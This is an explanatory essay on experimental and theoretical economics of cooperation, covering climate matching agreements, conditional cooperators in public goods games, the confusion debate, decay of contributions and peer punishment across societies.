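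Molina and colleagues argue that a single country has no incentive to renege, even if it can, because the other can respond by reducing its unconditional cuts. This is correct if the other country learns of the breach before it chooses those cuts. Between governments, a breach may be discovered only after the partner has acted, in which case a country can gain 9 by reneging, as in the example. Detecting breaches quickly, or having partners contribute in small steps, would reduce the incentive to renege.

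Molina and colleagues accept that if both countries can renege freely, the first stage is "cheap talk", economists' term for statements that bind nobody and don't directly affect payoffs. The countries are then back in the original game, whose only equilibrium is the baseline. Matching therefore needs something that makes each country keep the promise it chose, though it doesn't need an authority to set each country's contribution.

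Molina and colleagues find some reassurance that governments would keep binding promises in international law, which requires states to carry out treaties in good faith, and in some governments' rejection of legally binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement. They reason that governments would hardly have objected if binding promises made no difference. But the refusals also suggest that governments avoid binding promises that they expect to be costly. Molina and colleagues reply that a promise to match asks less of a country than a fixed target does, because it costs nothing unless the other country acts, and a country may choose a matching factor of zero.

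Governments have made looser conditional pledges. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the European Union and Australia offered deeper emissions cuts if international ambition increased. At least up to 2023, the conditions governments attached to their Paris Agreement pledges concerned finance and technology rather than other countries' cuts.

The model also treats decades of decisions as a single round. In reality, countries can watch each other and adjust, which may help them keep their promises but also lets them delay or renegotiate. Molina and colleagues regard their analysis as a proof of concept. They cite experiments in which matching increased contributions to public goods, though people in a laboratory may have reasons to contribute that the theory leaves out.

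### More countries, and outsiders

With more than two countries, each can set a separate matching factor for each of the others. A unit from one country then draws a match from all the rest, so the price of a unit to that country can fall much further. If eleven countries all match one another one for one, each pays one eleventh of the cost of a unit. Molina and colleagues could not extend their proof to more than two countries and left this as an open problem.

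Kawamata and Horita (2014) simulated a similar scheme among six countries and regions, using estimates of their actual costs and benefits, and found substantially lower emissions. They did not test whether any region would prefer to stay out. Süring and Weikard's simulations in *Coalition Stability in International Environmental Matching Agreements* (2024) added a stage in which each region decides whether to join, and had members negotiate a common factor. In one version, agreements among only some of the regions were unstable. In another, where members matched only the contributions of outsiders, two regions formed a coalition that achieved more than a coalition without matching. Süring and Weikard assume that every unit of emission cuts brings a region the same benefit, however much others have cut. Outsiders in their model therefore have no reason to cut less when members cut more, so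 we can learn little about crowding out from their results.

*Potentially Harmful International Cooperation on Global Public Good Provision* (Buchholz, Cornes and Rübbelke, 2012) models a group of identical countries, some of which form a coalition and match only one another's contributions. The other countries choose their contributions freely. Matching means that each unit a member contributes yields more of the public good, so members contribute more. The outsiders offset this by contributing less, and each ends up better off than any member. With the payoffs of the two-country example, a low matching rate benefits the members only if they outnumber the outsiders by more than one.

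Buchholz and colleagues also allow negative factors, by which members penalise one another's contributions. A group of countries could do this by subsidising fossil fuels. A small coalition may choose a negative factor because it forces outsiders to provide more of the public good. Total provision can then fall below its level without any cooperation.

When the eleven countries with wealth 12 act separately, each contributes 1 and gets a payoff of 121. If three of them match one another one for one, each of the three contributes 6 and the outsiders contribute nothing. Total contributions rise from 11 to 18, but each member's payoff falls to 108. The three do better if they commit to a negative matching factor of one ninth or more, at which none of them contributes. The eight outsiders then contribute about 10.7 in total, less than the original 11, and each member gets 128.

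With one-for-one matching, a coalition of four would instead contribute 24 in total, and its members would get 144 each, more than the 126 they would get if none of them contributed. No member wants to leave, because the remaining three would stop contributing and the one that left would get only about 114. No outsider wants to join, because it gets 288 by contributing nothing and would get 180 as a fifth member. The agreement of four is therefore stable. It more than doubles the total, but provides little more than a third of the 66 that all eleven could provide.

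Molina and colleagues suggest a clause under which the agreement takes effect only if every country signs. In the example, a country that refuses would get 121 because the agreement would collapse, but it could get 396 by joining. The clause removes the reward for staying outside if the others would really abandon the agreement. But ten countries that went ahead without the eleventh would get 360 each, far more than the 121 they would get by abandoning it.

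## How many people contribute only if others do?

A matching commitment gives even a selfish party a reason to contribute, but only if something makes the promise binding. A conditional cooperator, someone who contributes more when others do, doesn't need a binding promise.

### Twenty-one answers from each person

Fischbacher and colleagues counted conditional cooperators using the strategy method, in which each student filled in a table stating how much they would contribute for each of 21 possible average contributions by the others. The students first had to answer ten control questions about the token game. They had no time limit and did not know what the others had chosen.

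Suppose the four students' ordinary contributions are 4, 6, 8 and 10, and a die roll selects the fourth student as the one whose table counts. The other three gave 6 on average. If her table has a 5 in the row for 6, she gives 5 instead of her ordinary contribution of 10. The project then receives 23 tokens and she earns 24.2. With a zero in that row, she would have earned 27.2.

A student who wrote generous numbers only to look fair could therefore expect to earn slightly less. Each table had a one in four chance of counting, so adding a token to every row cost a student 0.15 tokens on average.

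The 44 students fell into these groups:

| Type | Entries in the table | Students | Average ordinary contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators | Rise with the others' average | 22 (50%) | 8.4 |
| Free riders | Zero in every row | 13 (30%) | 2.0 |
| Hump-shaped contributors | Rise until the others give about 10, then fall | 6 (14%) | 9.0 |
| Others | Anything else | 3 (7%) | 12.7 |

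The free riders' ordinary contributions are hard to explain by self-interest. Fischbacher and colleagues note that a selfish student might give something in the hope that a conditional cooperator would respond. But one token from one student raises the average contribution of three players by only a third of a token. If the fourth player matches that average exactly, the giver gets back only about 0.53 tokens for each token given. Some of these students may not have understood the game.

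### Most people match less than one for one

Only four of the 22 conditional cooperators matched the others' average contribution exactly in every row. The rest mostly gave less, and just 11.9 percent of all the conditional cooperators' entries were above the others' average. Fischbacher and colleagues call this conditional cooperation with a "self-serving bias". When people play repeatedly, contributions tend to fall if everyone gives slightly less than they see others give.

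*The sophistication of conditional cooperators* (Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy, 2022) distinguishes weak conditional cooperators, who give about half of what the others give, from strong ones, who match one for one or nearly so. It draws on the same authors' earlier analysis of 551 people from six experiments, which classed 38.8 percent as strong. If the others average 10 tokens, a weak conditional cooperator gives about 5 and a strong one about 10, but the usual classification puts both in the same group.

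### Do the shares hold up?

With 44 subjects, a share of 50 percent has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. In *Conditional cooperation: Review and refinement*, Thöni and Volk (2018) therefore combined data from 17 replications, with more than 7,000 individual observations. They found that researchers had sometimes used different criteria to identify the types, and revised the definitions to settle ambiguous cases.

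The 551 people in Fallucchi and colleagues' earlier analysis filled in their tables in 397 different ways, and only two patterns, all zeros and exact matching, were common. The original scheme classifies people as conditional cooperators if their entries have a statistically significant positive rank correlation with the others' average contribution. Researchers have used different significance thresholds, and they identify hump-shaped tables by eye.

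Under the revised definitions, conditional cooperation was still the most common pattern, free riding was still frequent, and very few people gave a substantial amount whatever the others did. Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin (2022), in *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference*, put the average share of conditional cooperators at 62 percent and add that the replications, which come from several continents, usually find about 60 percent. Baader, Gächter and colleagues (2022), in *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation*, report that the share was similar across the 17 experiments, although these differed in group size and in the return on a contribution.

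So the pattern in the tables is well established. Whether it reflects a wish to cooperate is much less certain.

### Do people who match understand the game?

Someone who misunderstands the token game may think that the most profitable contribution depends on what the others give, as it would if the project paid out only above some threshold. Filling in a table with 21 separate answers may encourage this mistake. A selfish but confused person would then enter contributions that rise with those of the others, just as a fair-minded person would.

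In *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments* (1995), Andreoni estimated that about half of all cooperation came from people who understood free riding and cooperated anyway. In *Revisiting kindness and confusion in public goods experiments* (2002), Houser and Kurzban separated kindness from confusion by grouping people with computer players and telling them so. Nobody else benefits from what a person gives in such a group, so neither generosity nor fairness is a reason to give.

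Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016), in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, found that people divided into the same types when they played with computers as when they played with other people, and about half of those playing with computers were conditional cooperators. Those who misunderstood how to maximise their income cooperated more. Passing the standard control questions did not guarantee that a subject understood the game.

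That experiment and a similar earlier one had only 40 and 72 subjects, and they compared these subjects, who played with computers, to different people from other studies. Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin therefore had 845 people in Lausanne fill in the table for both human and computer partners. They told the subjects that the computers would choose at random and that playing with them would affect only the subject's own earnings.

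| | With people | With computers |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators | 76% | 69% |
| Free riders | 10% | 17% |
| Average entry in the table | 6.8 tokens | 6.0 tokens |

Only 7 percent cooperated conditionally with people and gave computers nothing, while 65 percent cooperated conditionally with both. The 7 percent excludes anyone who gave computers less but still something, but average contributions to people and computers were also close. People were not simply following the layout of an empty table either. When Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin filled in zeros beforehand for 64 subjects, 58 percent changed them to a conditional pattern for computer partners, although they would have earned more by leaving the zeros.

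Confusion is one possible explanation, but people may also be so used to cooperating that they do it even with a computer. Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin accept this possibility, but reply that the same habit could also lead people to cooperate unthinkingly with anonymous strangers in a laboratory, so the experiment would still not measure a considered preference. The difference matters outside the laboratory because confusion should fade as people learn what is in their interest, while a habit might survive.

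Participants' own accounts also suggest that many are selfish. In Burton-Chellew and Guérin's *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, more than half said they were trying to make as much money as possible for themselves.

### The replies

If subjects enter rising numbers in the contribution tables because they are confused, a clear explanation of the payoffs should flatten those numbers. Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, told some subjects which choices would maximise their own income and which would maximise the group's. This had no statistically significant effect on the contribution tables or on ordinary contributions. Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber (2012), in *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game*, compared the standard game with one that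 gave subjects only limited information, and concluded that mistakes do not necessarily inflate estimates of cooperation.

*Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) gave subjects more training and did not let them continue until they had answered every quiz question correctly. The mix of types among subjects then differed significantly depending on whether their partners were humans or computers, and subjects gave more to humans. When asked how much a selfish player should give if the others had given 30 tokens in total, no more than 4 percent of subjects answered incorrectly.

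Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, point out that 74 percent of the subjects in one of the two experiments failed a different question from the 2016 study, which asked whether the most profitable contribution in a round depends on what the others contribute. The correct answer is no. A person can work out that contributing nothing is most profitable in one case without seeing that this is true in every case, and some may believe that their own choice influences the others. The paper also cites an experiment with 2,042 participants in which about 40 percent misunderstood the game even after passing a quiz, and confusion substantially affected the mix of types.

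Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, object that Wang and colleagues could not show that the training reduced confusion, because they had no comparison group with the usual, shorter instructions. The trained subjects also still gave substantial amounts to computers, and Wang and colleagues suggest that these subjects were following social norms. In a reply to Strømland and colleagues, they argue that experimenters should minimise confusion instead of using it to explain cooperation.

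Trained subjects contributed more to humans than to computers, which is good evidence that some cooperation is social. We can't infer from this how much of the 62 percent is social, because most of the replications used less training and had no computer partners for comparison.

### Matching only when it helps

Fallucchi and colleagues also looked for confusion, but they kept the partners human and changed the payoffs so that blindly copying others would sometimes hurt everyone.

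Besides the token game, their subjects played three games in which even a selfish player would give something. In the simplest, each extra token a player keeps is worth less than the last, so a selfish player gives 7 whatever the others do. If the others give nothing, copying them leaves everyone worse off than giving 7 would, because the player earns 11.6 instead of about 13.1 and each of the others earns 2.8 less. If the others give 15 each, a player who matches them earns about 1.9 less than by giving 7, but raises the others' combined earnings by 9.6.

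In another game, the selfish contribution falls from 9 to 4 as the others give more, much as each country in the two-country example cuts back when the other contributes more. In the third, it rises from 4 to 11. In all three games, the selfish contribution equals the others' average when that average is 7. Someone who understands the game and wants to cooperate conditionally would make the selfish contribution when the others' average is below 7, and match that average when it is above 7.

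About a quarter of the subjects were strong conditional cooperators in the token game. In the other games, most of them matched others' contributions when matching raised the group's earnings and otherwise made the selfish contribution. A person who copied numbers without understanding the payoffs would be unlikely to switch at the right point in several games.

Confusion is therefore an unlikely explanation for most of this quarter. But we can infer little from this result about weak conditional cooperators. It is also hard to reconcile with the Lausanne result, where 10 percent matched people exactly and 8 percent matched computers exactly. A norm of doing as others do might explain both results if people apply it even when their partners cannot benefit.

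### Reciprocity, conformity or a dislike of inequality?

People who do want to cooperate may be returning a kindness (reciprocity in the strict sense), doing what others do (conformity), or trying to avoid unequal earnings. In the token game, players who give the same amount earn the same amount, so someone who dislikes inequality will match the others regardless of why they gave.

Katuščák and Miklánek (2022), in *What drives conditional cooperation in public good games?*, separated these motives by having each subject fill in four tables. From table to table, the researchers changed where the other players' contributions came from, removing one motive at a time.

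| Other players' contributions | Numbers the subject responds to | Motives that could play a part |
|---|---|---|
| Their own choices | Their average | Reciprocity, conformity, dislike of inequality, confusion |
| Copied from people outside the group | Their average | Conformity, dislike of inequality, confusion |
| Drawn at random by a computer | Their average | Dislike of inequality, confusion |
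| Drawn at random by a computer | An average of unrelated random numbers | Confusion |

"Confusion" here covers everything the other motives do not explain, including anchoring, which is letting an irrelevant number influence a decision. All the players were human, so every contribution benefited someone, which avoids doubts about who collects a computer's earnings.

People gave more in the rows with higher numbers even when the numbers were irrelevant. Katuščák and Miklánek attribute about two thirds of conditional cooperation to the leftover factors behind this pattern, a quarter to dislike of inequality, a tenth to conformity and almost none to reciprocity. They then repeated the first and last tables with separate groups, in case subjects had missed the differences between the four tables. In that test, the leftover factors accounted for 59 percent of conditional cooperation overall,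 and 45 percent among subjects who showed a strong understanding of the instructions.

The percentages rest on the assumption that the motives simply add up. Katuščák and Miklánek had also raised the return on each token from 0.4 to 0.75, to attract more conditional cooperators. Giving a token therefore cost 0.25, less than half the cost in the original game, and the mix of motives might differ when giving costs more.

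In an earlier experiment, Bardsley and Sausgruber (2005) attributed two thirds of conditional cooperation to reciprocity and one third to conformity. They did not isolate the dislike of inequality, so some of what looked like reciprocity may have been a wish to even out earnings. Fallucchi and colleagues, however, think that complying with a norm explains the behaviour of their strong conditional cooperators better than dislike of inequality does. The two findings are compatible if the people who match others most closely have different motives from the rest.

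If people's main social motive is dislike of inequality, they should respond to how much others contribute even when those contributions are forced, whereas if it is reciprocity, they should respond only to voluntary contributions.

### Is a conditional cooperator always one?

Studies that repeat the same game with the same people give mixed results. In one by Volk and colleagues (2012), described by Baader and colleagues, people filled in the table three times over five months. Half were the same type each time, and 71 percent of these were conditional cooperators, so about a third of all the subjects were of this type throughout. In two studies of the sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which one player moves first and the other responds, conditional cooperation became less common with repetition. But the sorted groups in Kölle and colleagues' experiment showed that a person's type has some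 predictive value.

Baader and colleagues varied the payoffs of a sequential prisoner's dilemma while keeping its structure the same. 138 online workers and 152 Nottingham students each played eight versions, stating in advance how they would respond to cooperation and to defection. They learned no results until the end, so they could not react to how others had treated them.

Depending on the game, 27 to 48 percent of the online workers and 28 to 48 percent of the students were conditional cooperators. More than 70 percent of each group changed strategy at least once. Participants were more likely to return cooperation when defecting would have gained them little and cost the first player a lot.

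Such changes can occur even if people's preferences are stable. In one of the games, a player who defects after the other has cooperated gains 100 points, and the other loses 410. In another, the defector gains 300 and the other loses 320. Someone who values a cooperative partner's points half as much as their own, and places no value on a defector's points, will return cooperation in the first game but defect in the second. An experimenter would classify that person as a conditional cooperator in the first game and a free rider in the second.

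Selfish people who sometimes make mistakes could produce a similar pattern, because they would make fewer mistakes when mistakes cost them more. To tell the two explanations apart, Baader and colleagues had students play 64 such games and estimated both the noise in each person's choices and the weight that person put on the partner's payoff. The weight was significantly positive for 66 percent of the students who moved second. In a 2024 revision of the paper, which *Economic Theory* published in 2026, they conclude that conditional cooperation depends on how social preferences interact with a game's incentives, and is not a fixed trait. Only 6 percent of the second movers returned cooperation in every game, while 12 percent always chose whatever earned them the most.

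## Why does cooperation decay when the game is repeated?

When people play a public goods game repeatedly, they usually begin by giving around half of what they have, then give less as the rounds go on. Economists call this fall in average contributions decay. Andreoni (1988), in *Why Free Ride?*, gave 70 students from introductory economics courses 50 tokens each in each of ten rounds. They played in groups of five, and each token contributed paid half a token to every member of the group. Some groups stayed together, while a computer reshuffled the others after each round.

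| | Average in round 1 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Gave nothing in round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed groups | 24.1 | 18.4 | 5.8 | 70% |
| Reshuffled groups | 25.4 | 23.1 | 12.2 | 42.5% |

Contributions fell under both arrangements, but they fell further in the fixed groups, even though members of those groups had more reason to encourage one another. Other experimenters did not consistently find this. Of the 13 early comparisons reviewed in *Partners versus Strangers* (Andreoni and Croson, 2008), five found that fixed groups gave more, four found that reshuffled groups gave more, and four found no difference. The results may be mixed because reshuffling makes people's choices more erratic without changing how much they want to give.

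### How small shortfalls add up

Conditional cooperation can produce decay even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose each of four players gives 90% of the average the other three gave in the previous round. If they all start by giving 10 tokens, they give 9 in the next round, then 8.1, and about 3.5 by the eleventh round. None of them is a free rider, and each would give 9 again if the others went back to 10.

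If a free rider replaces one of the four, each of the remaining three sees two givers and one person who gives nothing, so the average they see is two thirds of what each giver gave. They contribute 0.9 of that average, so their giving falls to 0.6 of its previous level at each step.

| Steps | No free rider, everyone gives 0.9 of the average | One free rider, the others give 0.9 of the average | One free rider, the others match exactly |
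|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 9 | 6 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 8.1 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The last two columns show what each of the other three players gives. Imperfect matching or free riding alone can cause decay, so we can't tell from the arithmetic which matters in real groups. That depends on how closely people match others and what they expect others to do.

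### Measuring preferences and beliefs separately

Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, measured both in 140 students in Zurich. Each student filled in a contribution table for the token game and played ten ordinary rounds in reshuffled groups. In every round, students guessed the average contribution of the other three members, were paid a little for accuracy, and then learned their group's total. Half of the sessions began with the table and half with the ten rounds.

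According to their tables, 55 percent of the students were conditional cooperators and 23 percent were free riders. In the ordinary rounds, average contributions began at 8 tokens and fell by about 0.64 tokens a round. In almost every round of every session, the students on average expected the others to contribute more than they actually did.

A student's table and guess together predict her contribution. If she expects an average of 10 and her table has a 5 in the row for 10, she is predicted to give 5. Fischbacher and Gächter found that students typically gave more than predicted, an amount between the table entry and the guess. They estimate that the student in this example would give about 7.5 in the first five rounds and 6.7 in the last five, leaving out the 10 percent of students who fitted no clear type. They suggest that some students may have given extra early on to raise everyone's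 expectations, even though the groups changed.

Expectations adjusted only part of the way towards what students had just seen:

new expectation = 0.57 × old expectation + 0.42 × others' last average + 0.12.

A student who had expected 9 and saw 6 would therefore expect about 7.7 in the next round. Expectations hardly fall unless contributions do, because the two weights add up to nearly one.

To find the cause of the decay, Fischbacher and Gächter simulated the ten rounds under different assumptions, starting from the students' actual choices in round 1.

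| How simulated players contribute | If they expect exactly what they saw last round | If they revise expectations as the students did |
|---|---|---|
| They match their expectations exactly | Contributions stay at 8 | Contributions stay close to 8 |
| They use the students' own tables | Contributions fall much faster than they really did | Contributions fall about as they really did |
| They all use the average table | Contributions fall too fast, then level off | Contributions fall about as they really did, then level off |

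Growing pessimism can't be the main cause, because contributions barely fall in simulations where players contribute exactly what they expect others to contribute. Even on the least favourable reading of the estimates, the way students revised their expectations could explain a decline of at most 14 percent over nine rounds. Contributions fall substantially only when the simulated players match their expectations imperfectly, as the students did.

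Differences between players matter little to the decline, which is nearly the same when everyone uses the average table. In that table, a player gives 0.956 tokens plus 0.425 for each token in the others' average. But the free riders' zeros help flatten the average table, so this comparison alone doesn't show that free riders are unimportant. If we leave out the 23 percent of tables that contain only zeros, the slope rises from 0.425 to about 0.55, still far below the slope of 1 for exact matching. This supports Fischbacher and Gächter's conclusion that contributions would fall even without free riders, who only speed up the decline.

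Fischbacher and Gächter estimated some of the simulation's weights from the same ten rounds that it reproduces, so its close fit is partly to be expected. The simulation also predicts averages better than individual choices. The rank correlation between simulated and actual contributions was 0.46.

By the last rounds, a conditional cooperator who expects little from others gives almost as little as a free rider. The decline therefore doesn't show that the students became selfish. Those who filled in their tables after ten rounds of falling contributions submitted much the same tables as those who had not yet played.

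### Learning, strategy and the restart

Two other explanations don't assume that anyone wants to match what others give. One is that people misunderstand the game at first and gradually learn that they earn more by keeping their tokens. The other is that selfish players understand the game but suspect that some of the others will cooperate if encouraged. The selfish players contribute early to keep the others contributing, then stop as the end approaches.

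| Explanation | In reshuffled groups | In the last round | After an unexpected restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect matching | Contributions fall gradually | Low, but not necessarily zero | They rise if people expect others to start afresh |
| Learning | Contributions fall gradually | Close to zero | They stay low |
| Strategic play | Little giving from the start | Zero | They rise in fixed groups |

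Andreoni tested whether learning explained the decay by unexpectedly telling some of his subjects, after the tenth round, that they had finished early and would play another ten. In the fixed groups, the average contribution immediately returned to within 0.2 tokens of its round 1 level and stayed close to early levels over the next two rounds. In the reshuffled groups, it rose from 9.9 to 14.5 tokens but had fallen to 5.3 two rounds later.

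This restart involved only 15 people in fixed groups and 20 in reshuffled ones, and Andreoni stopped it after three rounds because his budget was limited. But *Partners and strangers revisited* (Croson, 1996) repeated the experiment with a full ten-round restart and also found a much larger effect in fixed groups.

People who have learned that keeping their tokens pays more should not forget it when someone announces a restart, so learning alone can't explain why cooperation rebounds. The rebound also persists with longer experience. Andreoni cites an experiment by Selten and Stoecker in which subjects played 25 ten-round prisoner's dilemmas, each with a new partner, and cooperation still returned at the start of each new game.

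Strategic play explains it more easily, because members of a fixed group again have a reason to keep cooperation going for future rounds. But strategic play can't explain why Andreoni's reshuffled groups gave more than his fixed groups, or why 9 of the 30 people in fixed groups gave an average of 19.4 tokens in round 10. Five of those nine had given nothing in some earlier round, so they apparently knew free riding was possible and chose to give anyway. Croson's first ten rounds fit strategic play better, since her fixed groups gave more than her reshuffled ones.

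Imperfect matching can account for giving in the last round and in reshuffled groups, but not, by itself, for the rise in giving after the restart. In Fischbacher and Gächter's model, people's expectations depend on the previous round, so announcing a restart would change nothing. To explain the rise, we must also assume that the announcement led people to expect others to give more. That is plausible, but Andreoni did not ask his subjects what they expected.

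Burton-Chellew (2022), in *The restart effect in social dilemmas shows humans are self-interested not altruistic*, attributes the rebound in contributions after a restart to a mixture of strategic self-interest and mistaken beliefs about the payoffs. Contributions jumped even when people knew their partners were computers programmed to reproduce human decisions, so hopes of renewed kindness can't explain that jump, though habit might.

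### Do people react to others or to their own earnings?

In most repeated experiments, people learn both what the others gave and what they themselves earned. A conditional cooperator would respond to the others' contributions, while a confused but selfish person would respond to their own earnings. In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, Burton-Chellew and Guérin separated these two responses by varying what 616 people in Lausanne saw as they played nine rounds in fixed groups of four. Some groups saw only the other members' contributions or the group average, some only their own earnings, some both, and some neither.

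Contributions fell faster among people who saw only their earnings than among those who saw only contributions, by 1.7 percentage points a round (95 percent confidence interval 0.6 to 2.7). Anyone who understands the game can work out their earnings from the contributions, so this difference is hard to explain without some learning. Burton-Chellew and Guérin conclude that information about others had little or no effect on the decline.

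Other evidence supports this. In *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games*, people moved towards the most profitable choice by observing their payoffs, even when their partners were computers playing at random. *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* cites Burton-Chellew and West's meta-analysis of 237 public goods games, which found that people learn to defect sooner when it is easier to see that defecting pays best.

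But people can understand the incentives and still give. In his 1995 experiment, Andreoni paid some subjects according to their rank among the players. Mutual cooperation improves nobody's rank, so subjects paid this way have no reason to try to start it, and any giving suggests confusion. As Andreoni and Croson describe the results, many subjects under normal payment learned that free riding paid best well before they began free riding. They first tried to get others to cooperate and gave up when this failed.

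### Do the preferences themselves change?

Fischbacher and Gächter's explanation assumes that people respond to a given contribution in the same way throughout the game. Each of their students filled in only one table, so they could compare groups but couldn't see whether one person's preferences changed. In *The stability of conditional cooperation*, Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral (2020) had 134 people in Trento state their responses in all ten rounds of a two-player game. The first player could transfer 0, 50 or 100 tokens, which tripled in value for the recipient, and the second player could then do the same. Everyone chose a response to each possible transfer before learning which role they would have.

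In the first round, 67 percent of players were conditional cooperators and 22 percent were selfish. Of those who began by matching every transfer exactly, only 30 percent still matched exactly most often in the last five rounds. Of those who began as selfish, 77 percent were still selfish. The odds that a player would choose a conditional strategy fell by about a sixth each round, after allowing for what that player expected of others.

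The change may still have been a reaction to other people, since subjects who discovered that many others would exploit a cooperative partner might have decided to stop returning cooperation. To test this, Andreozzi and colleagues showed some first movers their partners' full set of responses, but conditional strategies disappeared just as quickly. They therefore think learning about the game probably mattered more. They also note that subjects could meet the same partner again, so some may have cooperated strategically in the early rounds.

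These results are hard to reconcile with the stable tables in Zurich. The students there who filled in their tables last had also seen ten rounds of results, but they did not have to reconsider a complete set of responses after each round. Reconsidering them that often may make people think harder about whether they want to return cooperation, or make it more obvious that they could earn more by not returning it. Imperfect matching is still enough to explain the decay in Zurich, but in Trento many people also became less willing to match.

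### Five years of repaying loans

Outside the laboratory, people may have years to learn how a joint project works. Sabin, Klinowski and Reed-Tsochas (2026), in *Punctuated decline of human cooperation*, followed 7,108 borrowers in Sierra Leone for up to five years. The borrowers took loans in groups, typically of five, and if a group did not repay in full, all its members lost access to future loans. Each member could therefore gain by leaving part of the repayment to the others.

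Among groups that went on to another loan, the share of each monthly instalment that they paid on time fell by an average of 0.64 percentage points a month. The share rose by 4.24 points when a new loan began. These rebounds continued for years, long after members should have understood the arrangement. The gradual decline does not look strategic either, since a borrower who planned to default would gain most by doing so at once, before wasting money on repayments. Borrowers described other members as having become "relaxed" or "tired of paying", and Sabin and colleagues conclude that people's motivation to cooperate wears off.

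This game differs from the token game because a member whose payment completes the repayment can profit from making it. The restart also involved more than an announcement, since borrowers received new money and the lender's staff reminded them of their responsibilities to the group. To check whether groups were short of cash later in a loan, Sabin and colleagues measured how promptly each group paid anything at all, and found a similar pattern. Repayment also often improved in the last months of a loan, which is hard to explain if members were steadily running out of money. The rebound was larger with each new loan, but the decline that followed was faster.

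## What keeps conditional cooperation from collapsing?

When one member of a group gives nothing, a conditional cooperator in the ordinary token game can respond only by giving less. That also hurts the other cooperators, who then give less too. Cooperation may last longer if people can aim their response at the free rider, talk before they play, or choose their partners, but each works less well when people misjudge who contributed.

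### Making free riders pay

Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, added a second stage to the token game. Players saw each other's individual contributions and could pay to assign one another points. Each point cut the recipient's earnings for that round by 10 percent. Assigning one point cost the punisher 1 token, and assigning ten points to the same person cost 30.

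If three players give all 20 tokens and the fourth gives nothing, the free rider earns 44 tokens, compared with 32 from giving all 20 too. If each of the others assigns one punishment point, the free rider is left with 30.8, less than giving would have earned. But each punisher loses a token and would rather leave the punishing to the other two. If one of them does not punish, the free rider keeps 35.2, which is still more than 32. Punishment is therefore a public good too, and players who all know each other to be selfish would not provide it in a game with a known last round.

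The 112 students in Zurich punished anyway. They all played ten rounds with the option to punish and ten without it, some in fixed groups and some in groups that changed every round.

| | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, punishment | Last round, no punishment | Last round, punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reshuffled groups | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Fixed groups | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

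In the fixed groups, 82.5 percent of students gave everything in the last round with punishment, while 53 percent of the same students gave nothing in the last round without it. The further someone's contribution fell below the others' average, the more punishment points that person received. When students in fixed groups were punished after holding something back, they gave more in the next round 89 percent of the time.

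Students punished in much the same way in extra sessions where nobody met the same person twice, even in the last round, so they were not simply trying to get better behaviour later. Fehr and Gächter attribute the punishment to anger. When they asked 33 other people how they would feel about someone who gave 2 while the rest gave 14 to 18, the median answer was 6 on a seven-point scale of anger and annoyance.

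In the first round, groups earned about 40 percent less with punishment than without it. By round 4, the fixed groups were earning more with punishment, but the reshuffled groups took nine rounds to reach that point. By the last round, punishment had raised earnings by roughly 20 percent in the fixed groups and 10 percent in the reshuffled ones. Punishment raises a group's earnings only once the threat is credible enough that people rarely need to carry it out.

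### Punishing people who contribute

Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran a similar experiment with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Groups stayed together for ten rounds, and each token spent on punishment took three tokens from the person punished. In every city, some people punished group members who had given at least as much as they had, which the researchers call antisocial punishment.

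| City | Average contribution, no punishment | Average contribution, punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Punishment raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities and made no significant difference in the other five. The cities differed only slightly in how harshly people punished free riders, but greatly in how harshly they punished contributors. Contributions were lower where this antisocial punishment was more severe, with a rank correlation of −0.90. People who expect to be punished for giving a lot as well as for giving a little have less reason to give more.

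Revenge is a likely motive for antisocial punishment. Players did not learn who had punished them, but a free rider could guess that a high contributor had done it. People who were punished more in one round punished contributors more in the next. Some antisocial punishment may have been well meant, since a player who punishes someone for giving the same amount as they did may want the whole group to give more.

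Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries where the rule of law is weaker and where people are more tolerant of tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. A correlation across 16 student samples can't establish causation. Still, informal punishment worked best where institutions were strong, which suggests that it can't easily replace weak ones.

Groups can also take the decision to punish away from individuals. *Democratic Punishment in Public Good Games with Perfect and Imperfect Observability* (Ambrus and Greiner, 2015) found that cooperation and earnings were higher when members voted on whether to punish someone than when individuals punished on their own, mainly because voting curbed antisocial punishment. But *Monopolizing sanctioning power under noise eliminates perverse punishment* (Fischer, 2016) found that when players had imperfect information, centralising punishment ended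 misdirected punishment without increasing cooperation.

### Talking before play

Selfish players have no reason to believe promises that nobody can enforce, but conditional cooperators may only need to be confident enough that the others will give, and talking with them can provide that confidence.

Casari and Cason's experiment showed that even unenforceable promises can increase cooperation, though people often break them. Partners will probably stop believing people who keep breaking their promises.

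Talking also does not remove the causes of decay. A conversation might bring contributions back up, but they will start to fall again if people still match imperfectly or the group includes a free rider. The group would have to keep talking or use the conversation to agree on another remedy.

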